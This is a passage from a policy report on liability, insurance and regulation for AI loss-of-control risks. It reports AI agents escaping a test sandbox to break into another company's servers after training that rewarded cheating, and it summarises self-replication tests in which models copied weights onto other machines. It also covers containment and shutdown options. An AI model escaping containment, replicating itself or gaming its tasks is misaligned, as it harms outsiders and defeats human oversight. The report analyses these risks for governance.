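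$2 billion ÷ *q*,

which in this case is $20 billion. Weil allows for this when he proposes spreading the charge for a catastrophe across the smaller cases that courts can hear. Shavell's rule of doubling the damages when half of injurers escape suit works in the same way.

As near misses become rarer, the award grows until the developer cannot pay it. A developer worth $100 billion can pay an award of $2 billion ÷ *q* in full only if *q* is at least 2%.

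| Chance of a successful near-miss suit (*q*) | Award needed | What a $100 billion developer expects to pay | Share of the $2 billion expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion | 100% |
| 2% | $100 billion | $2 billion | 100% |
| 1% | $200 billion | $1 billion | 50% |
| 0.1% | $2 trillion | $100 million | 5% |

The required probability of a near miss depends on the size of the risk and can be far higher than 2%. A developer that creates a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster imposes $100 billion of expected harm. If the developer is worth $100 billion, it bears the full cost of that risk only when a near miss is certain.

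Extinction is an even harder case. Weil imagines a developer with an even chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected profit is $50 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would come to $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of those deaths to $80 billion. A developer that had to pay $80 billion for taking the risk would not go ahead. But if it could never pay more than $100 billion, it would still profit from going ahead unless a successful near-miss suit was more likely than not.

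The calculation also assumes that preventing near misses helps to prevent catastrophes. A developer might instead train its system out of the behaviour that leads to lawsuits without reducing the underlying danger. If this halved *q* while the courts kept using the old figure, the developer's expected payment would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion and the public would be no safer. Weil shares this worry, and would impose the largest punitive damages where preventing the accident would also have reduced the greater risk.

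Weil acknowledges how much the scheme depends on near misses. He accepts that if developers and their insurers can be confident that none will happen, they may rationally take far too much risk, and other policies would then be necessary. He sees no strong reason to expect that situation.

Weil also accepts that a developer might release a system that looked safe on all the available evidence and then killed everyone. The prospect of having to pay would not prevent this, because the developer would not have known about the risk. He told Filan that only an outright ban could deal with that case and that expecting policy to solve it was asking too much. Miotti and other campaigners for a ban would say this is the case that matters most.

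### What the courts would have to change

Courts already award punitive damages, but Weil's version conflicts with two of their rules. A plaintiff must show malice or recklessness, and Weil expects even carelessness to be hard to prove against AI developers. Judges also read constitutional due process as limiting how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, and in the clinical trial case Weil's punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation.

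Weil argues that neither rule suits the economic purpose of punitive damages, which is to add deterrence where compensation provides too little. Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky made a similar argument decades ago, and courts did not follow it. Filan said this made him nervous, and Weil agreed that it should. Many lawyers think punitive damages exist to express society's disapproval, and on that view it seems wrong to punish a company that was only slightly careless or unlucky.

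A state legislature could drop the malice requirement. A statute would also give developers advance notice, which might answer part of the due process objection. But when American legislatures reform tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. Weil hopes that if the public demands strong action on AI, making companies pay for their risks will seem moderate compared with a ban, and he wants a detailed proposal ready by then.

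Another, smaller obstacle could be that a defendant normally pays only for foreseeable harm. Developers themselves talk about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, so harm of that general kind is foreseeable. The particular way a system goes wrong usually isn't, so a case may depend on how broadly the judge defines the harm that had to be foreseeable.

The law also undervalues deaths. In almost every American state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. Under a strict reading, damages would be zero if everyone died at once and without pain, because there would be no grieving relatives and no medical bills. Weil doubts that any court would be so literal. But the punitive damages he proposes are meant to stand in for the compensation that a catastrophe would have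 required, so undervaluing deaths would tend to make those damages too small.

*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for changes that would make companies liable both for what their systems do and for the catastrophic risks they create. As Stanciuc reported, Weil told Bloomberg in October 2026 that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, yet "no one could be liable under current law." The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, and it is hard to show that anyone at a company intended what an agent did by itself.

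*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post from 2026, proposes treating whatever an AI system does as the act of the company that deployed it. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI intended the act, even if no employee did. The July break-in would then count as OpenAI hacking Hugging Face. Employers are already liable for their employees' actions on a similar principle, although courts have far more practice judging what an employee intended than what an AI did.

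### Insurance that rises with capability

Developers would pay punitive damages only after an accident, but compulsory insurance, the remaining part of Weil's scheme, would make them pay from the day they release a system. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the system could do and require that much cover, so more dangerous capabilities would need a larger policy. A developer that could not afford the policy, or persuade investors to put up the money instead, could not release the system.

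Requiring insurance also helps with developers who underestimate the risk. Weil's example is Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who does not believe that AI threatens humanity. A company whose leaders think a disaster is impossible will not worry about being sued over it, but they would still have to convince an insurer that the risk is low, and the insurer loses money if it underestimates risks. Weil admits that this is a bit of a hybrid. The duty to insure is an ex ante rule, much like a licence, except that an insurer makes most of the safety judgments.

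The insurance market may be too small to supply the coverage developers would need. Weil told Filan that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, enough to pay for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. His original paper had assumed that companies could insure against harms of up to $1 trillion. He would now start from a low figure and let developers prove that they can buy more. If a developer bought a $100 billion policy, ordinary compensation would cover harms up to that amount and punitive damages would cover the risk of anything larger. In the table above, a developer with $100 billion and a 1% chance of a near-miss suit had to be able to pay $200 billion. It would need a policy for the other $100 billion, ten times the usual maximum Weil described.

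Some insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants policymakers to build up the market so that insurance speeds up the use of AI. If insurers will not sell the policies that a mandate requires, the mandate effectively bans every developer without enough capital to insure itself. Weil would accept this where a system is too dangerous to insure. But an insurer may also refuse because a risk is unfamiliar, so a refusal is weak evidence that the system is dangerous.

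Insurance can also make companies less careful, which economists call moral hazard. In a 2025 article, Trout examined when insurers offset this by inspecting their customers, setting conditions and charging more for riskier behaviour. Insurers have sometimes paid for safety research and enforced their own safety codes. They have also underpriced risks to win market share, and encouraged customers to avoid liability by complying only superficially or hiding information.

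Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers. A company whose product injures its buyers loses sales, so it has a reason to be careful even without an insurer. It loses fewer sales when its model breaks into the servers of people who aren't its customers. Founders are also most likely to be overconfident about rare disasters.

Trout therefore favours a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophic risks at a few large developers. Ideally, these developers would all belong to one specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each member would have a reason to care how the others behaved, because a disaster at one would cost them all. Trout would forbid a developer from using a "pure captive", an insurer that the developer owns and that covers no one else, and doubts that the market will produce a suitable arrangement on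 its own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also argues for a mutual, which would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power already works somewhat like this. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what nuclear operators would have to pay after an accident and required them to insure up to that limit. The public carries the risk of losses above it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable.

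Bankruptcy already limits a developer's liability, so Trout doesn't see a legal cap as a favour to the industry. If the law sets a cap of $200 billion and makes a developer with $50 billion insure the full amount, its premiums will reflect a loss four times the most it could lose without insurance. Making only the developer liable also means insurers don't have to cover the same accident again for every business that used the model. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers much more careful, and thinks it would mainly lead them to build less.

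Nuclear insurers inspect plants extensively. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers operators' liability to the public, sends specialised engineers to the plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. A separate mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, it took the unusual step of sending them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer were fired as a result.

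Weil thinks this precedent is a poor fit for AI. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so regulators can require it and leave the public with little risk above the cap. Nobody yet knows how to do this for AI systems of any capability, and he most wants developers to bear the risk above the cap. With a $200 billion cap, the precaution worth $100 billion to society in the earlier $10 trillion example would save the developer and its insurer together only $2 billion. Removing the cap would change little, though, unless one of them could pay more than $200 billion.

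The nuclear system also relied on regulators throughout. Operators heeded the institute's warnings partly because it could take them to the government, and Trout does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation. The industry founded the institute, one of its best private safeguards, only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

### Lawsuits instead of regulation

In September 2026, a simpler version of the case for liability became prominent in American politics. The investor Joe Lonsdale argued in an interview that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, and presented this as a reason not to regulate them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, shared the interview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable". According to Stanciuc, Sacks and Bessent argue that existing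 liability laws work better than new rules.

Kessler's Wall Street Journal column *The Real AI Fear* (2026) gives an example from the car industry. In 2024 Mercedes and BMW won approval in Germany for systems that let a driver read a book until the car asks for help. In 2026 both paused these systems in favour of ones that need the driver's constant attention. The companies cited costs, but Kessler is convinced they feared liability, since a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash with the first kind of system and the driver for a crash with the second.

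If that is right, it supports Weil's claim that expected liability changes behaviour in advance. It is weaker evidence that liability can replace regulation, because the carmakers also needed official approval and a car crash is the kind of harm that Mercedes can afford to pay for.

In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, agreed with Lonsdale that companies should pay for the harm they do, but said this was no argument against regulation. He pointed out that commercial aviation has and needs both liability and regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the National AI Office, added cars, drugs and financial services as examples. She wrote that in each of these industries the government sets standards, checks that companies meet them and investigates incidents, and companies are liable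 for both violations and harm.

Marcus had faced this argument before, at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling the government agencies that supervise them, and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue AI companies. Marcus replied that lawsuits would be too slow and could take a decade or more. Hawley questioned whether they would be slower than Congress, and said the threat of a lawsuit was powerful by itself: "how would IBM like to be sued for a hundred billion dollars?" By 2026, according to Marcus, Hawley had come to advocate strongly for both liability and regulation.

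Hawley's remark about IBM is close to Weil's answer to Filan. Marcus goes too far in calling liability "pointless" without the right regulation, because a company that can pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. But the administration and Weil disagree about whether existing liability law is enough. Bessent and Sacks want to rely on it. Weil thinks it can't cover some of the things AI agents do and doesn't make companies pay for the largest risks, so his scheme would need new legislation.

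Existing law doesn't make clear who would pay for harm caused by AI. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over this because either the company that built a model or the business that used it could be at fault. Porcaro would let the victim collect from more than one party, while Trout would make only the developer pay.

Large punitive awards would also create a need for reporting rules. If a near miss could cost a developer $20 billion, the developer would have a strong reason to keep it quiet, and nobody can sue over an incident they haven't heard of. The White House prefers to rely on lawsuits, but in October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay.

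Weil would use other policies to fill the gaps that lawsuits leave, as long as new regulations did not take away the right to sue. One gap concerns models that anyone can download. If Meta published such a model, Chinese developers learned from it, and OpenAI hurried to stay ahead and released something harmful, no court would make Meta pay. Another gap is theft by foreign governments, which a developer may be unable to prevent however large the penalty. American courts may also be unable to enforce their judgments abroad. And if the government took over AI development, people could sue only where it allowed them to, and taxpayers would pay the damages.

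## The case for existing law and gradual adaptation

Supporters of early rules and supporters of redesigned liability both want legislators to act before a disaster. Those who prefer existing law and gradual adaptation doubt that anyone yet knows enough about loss of control to write good law against it. Their reasons differ, and several of them want more regulation than a preference for existing law suggests.

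### Learning by trial and error

The general argument is older than modern AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear, including those nobody predicted, and to learn from them. Wildavsky thought governments relied too heavily on anticipation. If people may not try a new technology until its makers have proved it safe, they don't find out how to make it safer. New technologies also remove old dangers, so a rule that delays a good medicine can kill people, just as a bad medicine can.

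Suppose a government has $10 billion to protect the public from 20 possible AI dangers. One of them will occur, but officials have no idea which. If they spread the money evenly in advance, they spend $500 million on the danger that occurs and $9.5 billion on the 19 that don't. If they wait, they can spend the whole $10 billion on the right one. Waiting loses its advantage if officials can guess well, if prevention costs much less than repair, or if the danger leaves no government to spend the money.

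Some AI rules have already missed their target. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive, called the act a "dog's dinner", according to Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*. The title suggests that Clegg objects to this law rather than to outside oversight.

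The policy researcher Dean Ball gives another example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Several laws and bills identify the most capable models by a technical threshold, usually the computing power used to train them. Ball says many such thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most capable but owe much of their ability to extra training after the main run.

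People who want earlier action can answer partly from Wildavsky's own theory. He described trial and error as accepting small dangers to avoid large ones, which works only while the mistakes are small enough to survive. He also accepted anticipation for dangers that people could predict and knew how to prevent. General loss of control fits neither case, because it may allow no second attempt and nobody understands it well. His theory therefore gives no reason to wait for it.

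Wildavsky's argument is still a good warning against detailed early rules, which may guard against the wrong thing. It applies less to rules that need less foresight. Being able to shut a system down, for example, is useful for many kinds of failure. A ban requires no prediction of how a system would fail, although it requires confidence that the danger justifies giving up the benefits.

### A dilemma that both sides quote

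In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what harm the technology does, industries and habits depend on it, which makes it hard to change. He cited an early British royal commission on the car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

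Opponents of early AI rules cite Collingridge's point that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, while supporters cite his point that it is hard to control once society depends on it. Supporters add that governments will find AI much harder to restrain once hospitals, banks and armies cannot work without it. Both sides cite Collingridge correctly, so his dilemma alone cannot settle whether to regulate AI early.

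Laws can become entrenched too. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026), a law professor at St. John's University, warns that any method of regulating AI will be hard to replace, even once its faults are obvious. Klonick's example is website cookie notices. They achieve fairly little, but building political agreement to replace them is harder than starting from scratch would have been.

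Ball describes how US export controls on AI chips expanded. The Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, promising tight control over a narrow range of products. Smuggling and workarounds followed, and within about two years officials were also regulating large data centres and the most advanced models around the world. The Trump administration dropped these worldwide rules in 2025, so rules aren't always as hard to remove as Klonick fears.

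Collingridge doubted that forecasts would ever become good enough, and advised people to prefer choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily. He concluded neither that governments should wait nor that they should regulate early. His advice favours legislators passing temporary rules with a review date, and counts against developers building any system that nobody could shut down. If general loss of control is possible, the advice supports acting before such a system exists, because the mistake could not easily be corrected afterwards. Someone who thinks loss of control is impossible can follow the same advice and leave the law alone for now.

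### Whether there is time to respond

Another argument is that AI may change society profoundly but will take a long time to do so. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress will. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. The idea goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. American factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. If AI spreads in a similar way, regulators will see many of its effects in a few places before they see them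 everywhere.

Kapoor and colleagues make this argument even though they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many people expect to cause explosive progress. They doubt that current tests properly measure whether AI can do this, because most use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, to get early warning if the results change.

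They also think existing institutions should change. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and want regulators to ask whether drug testing could be faster. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs many kinds of defence, and they regard resilience as the most neglected. Much of that work would have to happen before a disaster. Unlike the early rules in dispute, it would mostly strengthen the rest of society rather than restrict developers.

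The best reply is that a model can do harm before anyone adopts it. One of the models in the July break-in was still unreleased, and all of them were running in OpenAI's own tests when the agents reached Hugging Face. Slow adoption delays the harms of widespread use, but it does not protect against a system that escapes from the company developing it.

Slow institutions are also slow to respond to AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in June 2026 that AI was improving exponentially while governments and other institutions kept to their usual pace. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, he compared the situation to seeking military aid from trees. In the same week, Anthropic's research institute released internal data on models that had begun to help build their successors. The data don't contradict the tests by Kapoor and colleagues,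 because the models were helping with research rather than doing it unaided, but they suggest that progress could speed up before AI passes those tests.

Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, doubt that society still adapts reliably. They argue that people discover destructive uses of a new technology more easily than constructive ones, and that laws and customs then need time to catch up. Their examples are social media and industrially produced junk food. These harms built up over years in full view, so they offer little evidence about a sudden loss of control. They are a stronger objection to relying on gradual adaptation, because people had plenty of time to respond and, on this account, still failed to.

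The argument from slow adoption holds for jobs, medicine and most of the economy, even if general loss of control is possible. It applies to an escaped AI system only if the system would need money, computers and human help, and people could withhold them.

### Whether the break-ins were ordinary security failures

Klonick thinks many people drew the wrong lesson from what happened in July. Klonick says OpenAI's apology "doubles as an advertisement" because it described models so capable and persistent that they had found a way out. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this kind of thing "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products and so helps to sell them. In Klonick's view, OpenAI switched off its own safeguards and set up its containment badly. Some security specialists agreed, including Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who called the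 incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

The diagnosis affects which law would help. The day after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down or slow their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick argues that a kill switch addresses the danger of an overpowerful machine, which is how OpenAI presented the problem, but does nothing about careless testing. A switch would also be little help to a company that hasn't noticed what its agents are doing. But the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, a provision Klonick supports.

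Klonick does not think existing law is enough, either. The break-in exposed another company to harm with "no clear liability" and no outside oversight, and most AI rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. She would require incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, security standards for those tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. Most of these duties would apply before anyone was hurt. She opposes laws based on the assumption of runaway superintelligence, but many people who fear that outcome would support her proposals.

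Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, comes closer to defending the law as it stands. According to Bolt's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), he thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient to govern AI. His view carries some weight because his company was the victim. But Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). A right to sue puts less pressure on developers if victims don't use it.

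Lawyers are less sure than Delangue. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that Congress may need to change hacking law because it depends on human intent. Johnson (2026) expressed similar doubts about existing law in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Some experts told the Associated Press that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden because nobody has evidence that the developers designed their models to hack other networks, although lawsuits remain possible (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, offered the analogy of an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked, not intending what the tiger does but knowing it could happen.

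The tiger comparison would help a plaintiff only if the plaintiff knew whose AI had caused the harm. OpenAI did not disclose two earlier break-ins by its agents until outside researchers found them, and it probably had no legal duty to disclose them, according to Newsroom America's summary.

Klonick's argument also faces a technical objection. A badly built sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Peter Salib pointed to their training, which rewards models for completing tasks and had led these ones to look for ways to cheat. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) also called the episode a major security failure, but said its implications reached well beyond one model or company, because modern models can meet a request in ways nobody expected or wanted. If so, each company will need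 to strengthen its containment whenever its models get better at escaping it.

Klonick's diagnosis can be entirely right even if general loss of control is possible, since a careless test is one way a dangerous system could escape. That possibility is a bigger problem for Delangue's conclusion. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that liability can work against a company like OpenAI but does not cover AI agents with no owner. Existing law needs a defendant who can pay damages or obey a court.

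### What early rules could cost

Even rules that target a real danger can do damage. The familiar worry is capture, in which the companies an agency supervises end up shaping its decisions. This can happen without corruption, because officials who know less than the companies tend to defer to them. Ball acknowledges this risk but worries more about other groups. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, and a single powerful regulator would give all of them one place to lobby. They might, for example, win a rule requiring a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

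Rules can also concentrate power. A $50 million audit would take 0.1% of a company's $50 billion revenue, but half of a start-up's $100 million. Ball adds that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover smaller companies later, as the same capabilities become cheaper. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, face a further problem because they can't monitor how people use the models. According to Goodtech's *Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie* (2026), Delangue argued for open AI at the UN Security Council in September, saying that the danger lay in asymmetry and that closed models had failed to defend his company, Hugging Face. The company's business depends on open models, but the concern is reasonable. A rule that leaves the strongest systems to three or four companies gives those companies, and whichever government supervises them, a great deal of power.

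Delaying AI development means losing some of its benefits, and it may also send the work abroad. Ball thinks every month matters in the competition with China and sees no current path to global regulation. The chip controls also appear to have led China to invest more in making its own chips, which would eventually make the controls useless.

Someone who fears general loss of control can accept all of this and reply that these drawbacks are limited, while the harm from losing control might not be. This reply answers some of the drawbacks better than others. Lost benefits matter less if the alternative is a permanent disaster. Relocation is harder to dismiss, because an AI system that nobody can control endangers everyone wherever it was built, and a national rule that only moves the work elsewhere may achieve nothing. That is a reason to seek an international agreement, as Miotti does, but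 it is little help to a country that cannot get one. The dangers of capture and concentrated power grow with AI's abilities, so they are most serious in the future that supporters of early rules expect.

However, governments that decline to write rules early can still intervene later. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and OpenAI later delayed a model at the government's request. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays Politico's reporting that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now call this improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden proposed. Officials with broad emergency powers can also be lobbied, and companies have fewer chances to object than they would under a published rule.

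### Ball's private regulators

Ball's own proposal is meant to provide safety checks in advance without a central regulator. A legislature would create a commission to license private standards bodies. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its safety and security standards, and submit to an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners do not pay when criminals use it for fraud.

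The bodies would compete, which Ball hopes would keep costs down and produce better methods of supervision, including ones that use AI. Developers might choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, the commission could cancel a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would immediately lose its protection. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid bodies that certify reckless ones.

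The scheme does less to guard against loss of control. Ball would keep developers fully liable if a model escaped from an internal test and harmed outsiders, so joining would not protect them from those claims. Suppose a developer expects misuse claims of $300 million a year and certification costs $100 million. It gains $200 million by joining, and the auditors also examine its containment. But a developer that keeps its most capable model for its own research has no customers who could misuse it. It would save $100 million by staying out, even though its model may be the one most able to escape. Compulsory membership would bring in such developers, but it would also make the scheme much more like a licence.

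Ball concedes that ordinary liability would not fill that gap either. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball writes that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because the costs are so extreme that managers tend not to think about them. Ball suggests pooled insurance like the nuclear industry's, once people understand the risks better, or technical standards written narrowly for catastrophic risks.

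## Could control be regained once it was lost?

The argument for acting before people lose control of AI is strongest if they could never regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The difference matters greatly for the law, because legislators would have a chance to write better rules only if control could be regained.

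The report's definition also leaves out milder cases, in which recovery is fairly easy. Four situations are worth separating:

1. An AI agent leaves its test environment, but its developer can still switch it off.
2. Copies of a system run on machines that the developer doesn't own.
3. A system can resist every human attempt to stop it.
4. People gradually hand so many decisions to AI that nobody can afford to take them back.

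### An agent that its developer can switch off

The 2026 break-ins were of this kind. Recovery means noticing the agent, stopping it, changing any passwords it obtained and repairing other people's machines. Whoever runs the agent can do most of this quickly. In July 2026, agents in a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, acted against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

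Discovering an escaped agent can take much longer than stopping it. If a developer notices the agent after four days and stops it within an hour, the agent has spent 99% of the incident undetected, so better monitoring would help far more than a faster off switch.

A court order would usually arrive after the agent had been stopped, because a developer that knew about it would already have shut it down. Lawsuits and fines can still work as usual afterwards, because the developer still exists, has records of what happened, and can probably pay for the damage. Irreversibility is therefore not a reason for early rules in this case, though there may be other good reasons, such as making developers disclose break-ins.

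### Copies on other people's machines

An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run it. If an agent copied its weights to outside machines, the copies would keep running even if the developer switched off its own servers. The developer would have lost control, but the loss would be local as long as the machines' owners, cloud companies or network operators could still remove the copies.

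AISI measures how close models are to self-replication with a set of tests called RepliBench, which covers separate steps such as obtaining money and computing power, copying a model onto a new machine and keeping access to it. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report (2025) found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled more with the later steps.

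Success on separate steps can make the whole process look easier than it is. If replication took five steps and a model had an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). AISI treats failure on the tasks as evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't treat success as proof that it can.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested in May 2026 whether an AI agent could break into another machine and start a working copy of an AI system there. Among frontier models, the success rate rose from 6% with Anthropic's Opus 4 to 81% with its successor Opus 4.6, and from 0% with OpenAI's GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. The newer models copied the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, rather than their own. A smaller version of Qwen copied itself in 33% of attempts,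 using a single data-centre chip. Successful copies could then repeat the process on another machine.

The target machines had security flaws that the agents could exploit, so success rates against well-defended networks could be much lower. But the agents' hacking skills are improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) cites a February estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models exceeded that trend.

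Some copies of an AI model would be easier to find than others because of the hardware they need. The most capable models need many specialised chips, most of which sit in data centres where an operator can cut them off. Small models can run in more places. In October 2026 Anthropic said its experiments suggested that small models might be months away from replicating on household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. Removing a model from millions of homes would be much harder than removing it from a few hundred data centres, although models small enough to run on household devices are also less capable.

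Whether defenders succeed depends on how fast they remove copies compared with how fast the copies spread. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, each making an average of *b* new ones a day, and defenders remove a fraction *d* of the copies each day. After *t* days there are roughly

1,000 × (1 + *b* − *d*)ᵗ

copies. If *b* is 0.2 and defenders remove 30% a day, about 42 copies remain after a month. If they remove only 10% a day, there are more than 17,000. Waiting a week before doing anything would let the original 1,000 grow to about 3,600. Even the successful clean-up leaves 42 copies that could start again, so defenders would also have to repair the flaws that let them spread.

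Courts could help if they moved fast. In December 2023 the FBI got a court's permission to delete malware from hundreds of American routers that hackers backed by the Chinese government had taken over. A judge could authorise a similar operation against copies of an AI system. The order would let officials act themselves, so it wouldn't depend on the developer being able to obey. But an American order would not cover a server in another country. Damages would come much later, and only if someone could trace the copies to a company able to pay.

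Governments would also need to know when to step in. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also found that detection relied mainly on developers' own testing and monitoring. Their report for the American research institute RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommended shared criteria for detecting incidents, regular exercises and protection for whistleblowers, and asked governments to consider requiring developers to report incidents.

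RAND also ran a crisis exercise about rogue AI agents four times, with participants playing senior US national security officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) pointed to the need to establish who or what was responsible and to have a response plan beforehand. China has taken at least a formal step toward such planning. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

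### Systems that resist being stopped

A more capable system might anticipate the clean-up and work against it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes attacking the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that such a system would need to operate worldwide. The mildest measures would isolate a single facility. Stronger ones would disconnect networks or close groups of data centres. The most extreme would shut down electricity and industrial production over wide areas, which could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

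Shutting down infrastructure would only contain the system. Gruetzemacher warns that a shutdown might leave dormant copies that could restart when people restored power and networks. Authorities would have to find these copies, replace the equipment or leave some of it disconnected indefinitely. The best time to act would be the possibly short period after an escape before the system had spread widely or acquired backup hardware.

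In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three last resorts that the United States could, at least in theory, try quickly, alone and on a global scale.

The most destructive is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

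15 million ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Even then, the walls of data centres might protect the computers inside. The pulses would probably do enormous damage to power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake the operation for an attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but might not work. The internet has no central switch, and its networks pass traffic to one another at more than 1,000 exchange points. A handful of these carry a very large share of the traffic, so disabling the top 10 to 20, along with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most of it. But a rogue AI could still use satellites and private connections. The United States might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations running its central servers have their headquarters there, but a capable AI could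 use the numerical addresses directly. People would also have to organise the rest of the response without the internet while banks, hospitals and traffic systems failed.

The remaining option is to release another AI system to compete with the rogue one for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer thinks this is more promising than the other options but still highly speculative. The new system would have to be strong enough to beat the rogue one, and a system that strong might itself escape control.

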